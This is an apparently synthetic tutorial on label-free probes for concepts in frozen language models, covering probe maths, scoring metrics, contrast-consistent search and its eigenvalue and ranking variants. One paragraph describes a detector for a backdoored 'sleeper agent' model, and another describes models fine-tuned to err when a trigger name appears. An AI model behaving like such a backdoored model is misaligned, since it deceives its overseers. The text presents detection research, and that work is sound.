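# Label-free probes for graded concepts in frozen language models

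## Hidden states, probes and what counts as a label

A label-free probe is a small model that recovers a concept from a language model's internal numbers without examples rated for that concept. The concept can be yes-or-no, such as whether a statement is true, or graded. A graded concept, such as the severity of a patient's symptoms or the quality of an essay, holds to a degree, so items can be ranked by it.

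Most probes learn from labelled examples. Labels take time and money to produce, and for some concepts people cannot supply good ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried about false text that human raters fail to catch, and looked for a way to find truth in a model's internals without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method and similar ones replace labels with regularities already in the data. To understand these methods, readers need to know roughly what happens inside a language model, what a probe computes and how researchers score it.

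### From a text to a vector

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up in many probing studies, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

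h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each position by itself. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same vector in "river bank" and in "bank loan", and the two vectors drift apart as the layers add context.

A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Papers also call it an activation or a representation. Running a 20-token text through Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, produces 640 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors.

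In probing, the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by its own training, stay fixed while the probe learns. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) predicts diagnosis categories from hospital records with six frozen models, so only the probe learns from the labels. If the experimenter also adjusted the model's weights, a good score might mean only that the model had just learned the concept. Freezing also saves computation, since one can compute the hidden states once, store them and fit hundreds of probes to them.

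A probe for whole texts needs one vector per text. Two common choices are the hidden state of the last token and the average of the hidden states of all tokens. In Llama-type models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state is the only one that can reflect the entire text.

The pooling rule, which determines how a text is condensed, affects a probe's score, but the effect is small on average. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 distinct pooling rules over 17 concepts and three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the last token scored 0.764 on average and the best rule, which uses windows of tokens, scored 0.780. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap grew to between 0.04 and 0.11. Changing how the probe's direction was computed moved the score by about 0.15, far more than the average effect of the pooling rule. *Do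 Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the last token in its main experiments. It also tested a variant that computed directions from averaged states and scored each text by its highest-scoring token, but this never did better.

Whether averaging or the last token works better depends on the length of the text. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking*, found that averaging beat the last token in most layers of Llama-3-8B when the texts were a few sentences long. They then tried 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences contained the concept. The last-token score rose and fell in the right places, but a running average diluted those two sentences among all the others, which is a serious drawback for a concept that changes over the course of a text.

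### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a score s from a hidden state h:

s = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its own weight in w and adding the products; b is a constant. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = 0.1, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then maps the score to between 0 and 1. For a graded concept, the score itself can serve as the reading.

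The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the scores of all tokens. Because each token's score w·h is linear in its hidden state h, this equals the score of the average hidden state. With a nonlinear probe, the two generally differ.

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. A typical form is

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

where W is a table of weights, c and v are further lists of learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Such a probe can pick out hidden states that lie either very far or very little along some direction, with the middle excluded, which no linear probe can do. It also has many more parameters. With 64 hidden units on Llama-3-8B it has about 262,000, against 4,097 for the linear probe. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) used networks of this general kind with hidden layers of 32 to 256 units.

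In a check by Agarwal, a small network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 on toxicity in all three models, but it scored lower on hedging and causation because it fitted chance patterns in the training texts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an ongoing disagreement about how complex probes should be. Some researchers want simple probes because a complex one may learn to compute the property itself. Others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain.

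### A supervised probe from start to finish

Abdelwahab and colleagues followed the usual procedure to build a probe for ambition. They had GPT-4o write two texts modelled on each of a set of sentences from old books, one in which somebody shows ambition and one in which nobody does. In one pair, a character announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year" in the first text, and a character merely needs the followers to see something in the second. GPT-4o then labelled every text under a separate prompt, which the team had refined until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The team kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which left 11,854 texts.

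Next they divided the texts: 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the test. Each text went through the frozen model, and the researchers stored a vector for it at every layer. They fitted a separate linear probe for each layer by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps so as to reduce a loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is

L = −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

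with y = 1 for a text that has the concept and y = 0 for one that lacks it. The loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Validation texts serve for choosing settings such as the size of the steps. The test texts stay out of the fitting entirely, hence the name held-out test.

On the ambition test set, the probe reached about 91% accuracy at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. As a control, the team shuffled the labels before training, and accuracy on the true test labels fell to around 50%. The original score therefore depended on a real match between hidden states and labels. It may still slightly overstate how well the probe detects ambition, because the same generator wrote the training and test texts, and ambition could look different in other people's prose.

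### How to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe puts on the right side of a threshold, so 8 right out of 10 gives 0.8. It should be compared with a baseline, because if 8 of the 10 texts have the concept, a probe that labels every text positive also gets 0.8.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so it needs no threshold. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.5. Adding 10 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but flipping the sign of every score changes it from 0.75 to 0.25.

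Graded concepts call for measures that compare two orderings. Take four medical notes whose true order of severity is 1, 2, 3, 4, and a probe that ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Spearman's rank correlation starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each item. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. Here the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, counts pairs: those in the right order minus those in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Five of the six pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = 4/6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

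τ and ρ treat large errors differently. If a probe orders the four notes correctly except that it ranks the mildest as the most severe, τ is 0 but ρ is −0.2, because ρ squares the differences in rank and so gives large errors more weight. Neither measure depends on the distances between scores. A probe that gives the four notes scores of 0.01, 0.02, 5 and 90, from mildest to most severe, gets a perfect 1 on both measures even if the true severities are evenly spaced.

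*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes with ordered labels on frozen models that handle images as well as text. When the prompt spelled out the rating scale, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.756 to 0.938. With a neutral prompt, they were only 0.255 to 0.365 on one of the datasets, so the wording around an item affects what a probe can recover from its last token.

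### What label-free means

The supervised procedure uses the label only as y in the loss. This y can come from several sources, and defining "label-free" requires distinguishing them.

A human judgement of the target concept is the clearest case of a label. For example, a nurse might rate each note for severity from 0 to 10, or decide which of two notes describes the sicker patient.

Some probes are trained on labels of an easier concept than the one they are meant to measure. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) aims to produce graded ratings of answers but trains its probes on answers marked only good or bad. It assigns some of those marks without reading the answers, by counting those from strong models as good and those from weak models as bad. This takes much less work than rating, but it still gives each answer a rough value of the target, using a rule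 that somebody chose.

Structure in the data differs from a human label because anyone can establish it without an opinion on the target. For example, anyone can check that one passage precedes another or that one sentence negates another. A target derived from the model's own outputs, such as how much its answers to a repeated question vary, also needs no human opinion.

A probe is label-free if fitting it uses no human-assigned values of the target concept, whether fine or coarse. Fitting may use structure in the data or targets generated by the model, but not human ratings or easier labels that stand in for the target. The definition covers only fitting, so researchers may use labels to test the probe, and they must if they want to know whether it found the right concept. Labels can also influence the probe when researchers use them to choose the layer or the sign of the score, which is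 a problem when comparing it with supervised probes.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 happy prompts and 100 sad ones, and uses the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the direction w for a mood probe. The researcher knew the mood of every prompt before the model processed it, and w depends on those 200 known values. These values are labels by construction, so the probe is supervised even though no rater scored the prompts. The same is true if another language model writes the prompts, because the instruction to write a happy or sad text sets the label.

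One test for such cases is whether the builder could fill in a column of target values for the training items without consulting the model. The builder could do this for the happy and sad prompts. Burns and colleagues also write both texts in each pair, such as one that answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and one that answers "No". They know which text contains which word, but they never give their method the correct answer, so the column stays empty and the probe counts as label-free.

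The answer also depends on the target. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its input. Its builders used pairs of prompts in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the hidden states for the two prompts. The detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the fitting data contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. Nobody had labelled any cases of the target, but the builders knew which answer each prompt contained and used the answers as a stand-in. The detector is therefore a supervised probe for an easier concept that transferred very well to the target.

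Order in time also counts as label-free, though less clearly. *Chronological Contrastive Learning* (2026), a study of medical images, assumes that an irreversible disease does not improve, and learns from the order of a patient's examinations without severity labels. The assumption is about the disease, and nobody has judged an individual image. If a doctor had first selected the patients who were visibly getting worse, the selection would have added a human judgement of severity to the data. A later stage of the method trains on severity scores, so only the first stage is label-free.

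Early work on structure in hidden states looked for categories. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained a probe with only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase named an entity. The probe sorted the positive cases into finer groups, including persons in the early language model ELMo and dates in its successor BERT. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) inferred 2,000 latent states from a frozen BERT without using labels in the fitting, because they were concerned that a supervised probe may impose the categories it appears to discover.

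The probes that follow get their structure from five sources. The first is logical opposition. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for confident and opposite scores on a statement and its negation. The second is comparison between items, which supplies many constraints at once. Ranking ten cities by size, for example, raises 45 questions about pairs, and *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) fits probes to constraints of this sort. The third is order in time, which can stand in for a scale when something tends to grow or worsen. A temporal ranking loss penalises a probe when a later item fails to score above an earlier one. The fourth is persistence over neighbouring text. A subject or a mood usually outlasts a single word, so *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns how long each feature of the hidden states tends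 to last. The fifth is the model's own outputs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning.

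## Opposite answers as a substitute for labels

"Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question. If a probe detects truth from a model's hidden states, it should score one answer high and the other low, and anyone can check this without knowing which answer is right. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a probe to this requirement alone.

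### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS takes a set of unanswered questions and turns each into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" after a film review. For questions about the topic of a news article, Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and a random wrong one as two numbered choices, and ended the two texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2". Writing these questions required knowing the correct topic, but the order of the choices was random, so the fitting could not use that knowledge.

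CCS runs both texts through the frozen model and keeps the hidden state of the last token of each, h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text. These vectors differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording is probably larger. This is a problem because a probe that only recognised the word "Yes" would meet the method's only requirement, confident and opposite scores on every pair, but its scores would carry no information about truth.

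CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately. It averages all the "Yes" states and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" states:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the first reflecting the final word and the second reflecting truth. For one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, the "Yes" states might be (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the "No" states (−5, −1) and (−5, 1). The group averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first group and (0, −1) and (0, 1) in the second, which removes the difference in wording but keeps the difference in truth. Subtracting the average of all four states would change nothing, because that average is (0, 0).

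The example depends on having as many "yes" questions as "no" questions. If the answer to both were yes, both "Yes" states would be (5, 1), their average would be too, and subtracting it would remove the information about truth along with the wording. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the original experiments all used balanced datasets, and that imbalance can make the method fail. Balancing a dataset exactly requires knowing the answers, which matters for the claim that the method needs no labels.

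In practice, an unbalanced training set harms the probes less consistently than the arithmetic suggests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems. When every training solution was correct, the probes did much worse than with a balanced set. When every solution was wrong, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers.

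Normalisation removes only the difference in wording, so the most prominent difference left within the pairs may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step to the normalisation to remove other prominent features.

### The loss

The probe is a linear one followed by a sigmoid, p = σ(w·h̃ + b). Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the score of the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

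L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term measures confidence and is small when at least one of the scores is close to 0. Some examples show why CCS needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
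| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A probe trained on only the consistency term could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every input, and one trained on only the confidence term could do so by outputting 0 for every input.

In the table, the scores 0.8 and 0.1 have less than half the loss of 0.9 and 0.2, even though subtracting each score from 1 turns one pair into the other. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) noticed this unjustified bias towards low scores in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They corrected it by making the confidence term use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

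Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again takes no labels. To answer a question, CCS averages the two available estimates that the answer is yes:

p̃ = (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) / 2

For scores of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

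Training pushes such a probe's scores towards 0 and 1, so a score of 0.6 indicates failure or doubt rather than the degree to which a statement is true. Graded concepts need different constraints, such as those in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, which adapts CCS to rankings.

### Which end is true

Swapping the two scores of a pair leaves the loss unchanged. A pair with 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" has a loss of 0.05, and so does the pair with those scores swapped. Their combined scores are 0.85 and 0.15, which give opposite answers. A probe that scores every falsehood high and every truth low can therefore have the same loss as one that gets everything right. CCS finds a line in the space of hidden states but cannot determine which end corresponds to truth.

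Burns and colleagues note that logic could, in principle, identify which side of the probe means "false". If two statements land on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The side where this joint statement lands is the false side, provided the model handles "and" correctly. In their evaluations, however, they used the test-set labels to choose whichever reading of the probe was more accurate. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a separate labelled validation set and flipped any probe whose AUROC there was below 0.5.

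Choosing a probe's sign with labels uses only one bit of information from them, but it changes what counts as a good score. A probe with 30% accuracy becomes a probe with 70% accuracy, and no probe can score below 50% on the data used to choose its sign. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a replication of CCS, tested untrained probes with random weights and chose their signs with the test labels. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged about 75% accuracy. CCS still did clearly better, but it should be compared with random probes whose signs were chosen this way rather than with 50% accuracy.

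### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. Their ten datasets covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and fitted the probes on 60% of the examples.

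The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the team also tested a calibrated version that adjusts the threshold until the predictions are split evenly between the two answers. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 62.8% for zero-shot prompting, 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 71.2% for CCS. A supervised probe on the same hidden states reached 83.7%. The averages leave out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

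The advantage of CCS over prompting varied a great deal by model. With T5, CCS scored 71.5%, compared with 58.8% for calibrated prompting, but with RoBERTa it scored 62.1%, about two points below prompting. Its accuracy also varied less across prompt wordings, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, about half that of prompting.

Two further tests addressed whether CCS merely recovers the answers the model would have given anyway. In one, the researchers put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers noted that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's outputs simply by being unusual, rather than by making it give answers it internally represented as wrong. In a cleaner test, they gave DeBERTa product reviews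 in a format where its output at the last token had little to do with the question. Reading answers from the outputs was 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate.

The replication found that CCS does not identify a unique direction. It fitted CCS 20 times, each time forcing the new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy declined only slightly. With UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. The loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. A probe with a loss this high has overfitted, and often scores both halves of a new pair as true or both as false. It can still be accurate because the average of the two estimates tends to fall on the right side of 0.5.

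### A simpler rival

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency loss. It finds the direction along which the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ vary most across pairs, their first principal component, and labels each pair "Yes" or "No" by the sign of its projection onto that direction. Over the same five models and ten datasets, this method reached 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points behind CCS.

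A short piece of algebra makes the near-tie less surprising. Let a and b be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" states along some direction. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The first two terms are large when the states lie far from the centre, which resembles confidence. The last term adds most when a is high wherever b is low, which resembles consistency. Maximising the variance of the differences therefore rewards roughly the same properties as the CCS loss.

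Later comparisons gave similar results. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob" to see whether the probes tracked the truth or the model's wrong answers. On a scale where 0 means the probe follows Bob's errors and 1 means it matches a supervised probe in Alice's contexts, CCS and the principal component both scored 0.54, while a supervised probe on the same contrast pairs scored 0.75. When they fitted the unsupervised probes on all examples, with both names, the principal component fell to 0.36 and CCS to 0.15.

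Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods make similar predictions and that CCS depends more on its random start. They also proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. They concluded that CCS does not get its results from the logical structure of knowledge. This evidence suggests that the results come mostly from the contrast pairs, which cancel nearly everything except the answer.

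The principal component can also fail, depending on which token the hidden state is read from. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) compared it with CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, reading the hidden state either at the answer or at the full stop after it. At the answer, the two methods did about equally well on most of the nine datasets. At the full stop, the principal component dropped to near chance on three of them. It scored 56% on comparisons, 51% on the locations of cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS scored 92%, 98% and 93%. Lower-ranked components still contained the information. The fourth classified the comparisons with 94% accuracy, and the second reached 97% on cities and 92% on the reviews.

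### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

To explain what the two terms of the CCS loss contribute, Schouten and Bloem removed one at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. The usual explanation for the confidence term is that it stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Blocking that solution by other means, such as fixing the length of w, hardly improved accuracy with the consistency term alone.

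They explain that consistency is easy to satisfy when all hidden states lie close to zero along w, because every score is then close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term steers the probe towards high-variance directions instead, but this is a crude remedy because the concept of interest may lie in a direction with lower variance. The probe needs *relative* consistency, meaning that the sum of a pair's two states should be small compared with the spread of the states along that direction. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) had already recast the objective in terms of sums and differences within pairs, but without this comparison.

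One way to make the comparison is to take the variance of the differences and subtract the variance of the states themselves. In the formula for Var(a − b), the first two terms drop out and only the covariance is left. The method then looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

−2 Σ aᵢbᵢ, with aᵢ = w·h̃ᵢ⁺ and bᵢ = w·h̃ᵢ⁻

Each product aᵢbᵢ is negative when the two states of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, so these pairs raise the total, while pairs on the same side lower it.

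The new objective can select a different direction from the principal component. Suppose four pairs have the positions (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) along direction A, so the two halves are uncorrelated. Along direction B, they have the positions (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the two halves are always opposite. The squared differences add up to 36 for A and 16 for B, so the principal component selects A. The new objective is 0 for A and 8 for B, so it selects B.

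No gradient descent is necessary. If the rows of the matrices X₊ and X₋ hold the normalised states, the best direction is a solution of

−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊) w = λw

A vector w that solves this is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left, meaning that the matrix stretches or flips it without otherwise turning it. The eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretch, and here it equals the value of the objective along w. Standard software returns all the eigenvectors at once, ranked by eigenvalue, with no random starts. A second version of the method divides by the variance of the states instead of subtracting it. The objective in this version is 2 for perfect opposition, as in direction B, and 1 for unrelated halves, as in direction A.

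Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS gave the same result on every run. Where CCS varied between runs, they scored between its best and worst runs. On the three datasets where the principal component had failed at the full stop, the subtracting version scored 93%, 99% and 93%.

The ranked eigenvalues are arguably more useful than the accuracy, because they can be computed without labels and give some idea of whether the pairs isolate one feature. If the pairs do, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues decline gradually, and CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random initialization.

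On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, two eigenvalues stood out and CCS did little better than guessing. One item describes a host who served dinner to his guests and asks whether the more likely effect is that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme positions along the first eigenvector and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second eigenvector picked the plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs at 68%. The eigenvalues correctly indicated that the pairs contained two contrasts, but someone had to read examples to identify the first and use labels to confirm the second. Likewise, a single dominant eigenvalue is evidence that the pairs isolate a contrast, but it does not identify which one.

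### Truth and negation together

Negation is the best-studied case of two contrasts in one dataset. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Unlike appending "Yes" and "No", writing such pairs requires knowing which sentence is true, but the calculation doesn't use that knowledge. It depends on the product of each difference vector with itself, which doesn't change when the difference is reversed. A direction found on affirmative sentences ranked new affirmative sentences with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated sentences the AUROC was 0.079, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards.

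Mixing affirmative and negated pairs did not fix this when Vicidomini tried it. The first principal component had a cosine of 0.959 (where 1 is identical) with a direction along which true and false swap places whenever a sentence contains "not". Its cosine with the direction that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence was only 0.157.

Schouten and Bloem used the eigenvalue method to look deliberately for several directions. They took statements that place a city in the right or the wrong country, each with and without "not", which gives four versions per city. They then looked for directions along which the four versions cancel out when added together. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, and the next two captured sources of confusion. The second separated statements by whether the country was right, ignoring the "not", which amounts to the reversing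 direction that Vicidomini found. The third separated negated from affirmative statements.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used negation to audit CCS probes instead of improving them. They paired a harmful statement, such as a slur about a group, with a safe one that contradicts it, and appended "Yes" and "No" to both. An ordinary CCS probe then gives four scores. Suppose it gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". Their contradiction index multiplies the scores that should not both be high and adds the products:

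0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17

A second measure, polar consistency, tests whether scores that should match are close, as 0.92 and 0.89 are. It is negative if the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. Low positive values are good on this measure, as are low values on the contradiction index. Neither measure shows whether the probe's sign is correct, because a probe that consistently favoured the harmful statements would get almost the same results.

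The team applied these measures to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the extra token but removes the opposition in meaning. If the probes had reacted only to the extra token, the results should have stayed the same. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, polar consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between negated and freely reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The larger models therefore seem to respond to the meaning of "not", although "ttt" also makes a sentence ungrammatical, which could explain some of the change. For the smaller models, the control is weak evidence either way, because only 19% of their layers separated harmful from safe statements with the 62.5% accuracy required for inclusion in the analysis.

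## From yes or no to more or less

The CCS loss suits yes-or-no concepts such as truth, but not graded concepts such as severity or politeness. A concept is graded if one item can have more of it than another. Being prime is not graded, because 7 is no more prime than 5.

### Degree, probability and order

A probe's score for harmfulness could give a degree, a probability or only an order. A degree measures how harmful a text is. A probability treats harmfulness as yes or no and measures how likely the text is to be harmful. An order shows that one text is more harmful than another, but not by how much.

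Degree and probability can rank the same texts differently. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". A filter might give the punch a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might find the slashing more severe. The filters described in that guide block text based on probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the equivalent guide for its cloud service, describes separate scores for probability and severity, and either can be high while the other is low. Its sample blocked response scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity in the dangerous content category.

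After the sigmoid, the score of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels is a probability. It estimates how often texts with similar hidden states are labelled "harmful". Researchers can often read it as a degree of harm, because labellers tend to disagree most about mild cases. This reading fails for a remark that is either a death threat or a joke between friends. If the chance of a real threat is 30%, the remark should score 0.3, below a petty insult that everyone agrees is harmful.

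Uncertainty about truth is also different from a degree of truth. *Does It Know?* extends CCS to uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), in which a probe trained on unlabelled data sorts statements into true, false and uncertain. Discarding the verdicts on uncertain statements improved accuracy across a range of models and tasks. The paper also introduces TYMES, a small test dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. A model cannot have learned about events after its training cutoff, so a good probe should classify statements about them as uncertain. Those statements are still either true or false, so the uncertain class reflects missing information rather than a middle degree, such as lukewarm between cold and hot.

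### What comparisons leave open

Graded concepts suit comparisons because it is often easier to judge which of two items has more of something than to put a number on either. Comparisons can determine the order of the items, but not how far apart their scores are. Suppose medical note A is milder than B, and B is milder than C. The severity scores 1, 2 and 3 satisfy both comparisons, and so do 1, 2 and 300. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether C is twice as severe as B, or whether the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B. In general, if the scores s satisfy a set of comparisons, then so do the scores g(s) for any strictly increasing function g, because g(s_A) < g(s_B) exactly when s_A < s_B. If nobody says which item in each pair has more, the whole order can also be reversed.

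The spacing between scores depends on the loss. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that A beats B to σ(s_A − s_B), which gives the loss −log σ(s_A − s_B) when A wins. If A wins three out of four comparisons with B, the best-fitting score difference is about 1.1, since σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75. The score difference therefore reflects the probability that A wins. If A always wins, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the final difference depends on when training stops.

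The choice of pairs also determines what the score measures. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to a linear probe on a frozen model that handles images and text. One version compares captions from the web with altered captions for the same image. Probes trained on different kinds of pairs gave high scores to different things.

### Contrast-consistent ranking

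In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues adapted CCS so that the probe finds the order of items in a list. Their method, contrast-consistent ranking (CCR), takes a list and a criterion, such as countries and size, and comes in three forms.

The pairwise form keeps the CCS loss and changes only the questions. A question might be whether Canada is larger than Brazil, with "Yes" appended in one text and "No" in the other. A list of eight items gives 28 pairs, or 56 questions if each pair appears in both orders. Burns and colleagues found that CCS can work with as few as eight contrast pairs, so a single list can supply enough training data, but the number of texts to run through the model grows with the square of the list's length.

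Pairwise answers can also be circular. The probe might put Canada above Brazil, Brazil above India and India above Canada. Each answer comes from a different hidden state, and the loss doesn't require the three to be consistent. To get a ranking, the method gives an item one point for each comparison it wins. In this example each country gets one point, and the method breaks the tie by adding up the raw scores behind the answers.

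The pointwise form needs only one text per item, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. It takes the hidden state x at the blank, normalises it across the list and computes a score s = σ(w·x + b). Ranking items by these scores cannot produce a circular order, because if Canada scores above Brazil and Brazil above India, Canada must score above India. The loss compares items using their scores.

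Stoehr and colleagues tried the original CCS loss on these scores, but it suits them poorly because it demands opposite scores for every pair. If Russia scores 1 and Brazil 0, no score for India is the opposite of both. Their margin loss asks only that two items be some distance apart:

L(A, B) = min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

They set the margin m to 0.2. The first inner term is zero when B scores at least 0.2 above A, and the second is zero when A scores at least 0.2 above B. The loss is the smaller of the two terms, which simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|).

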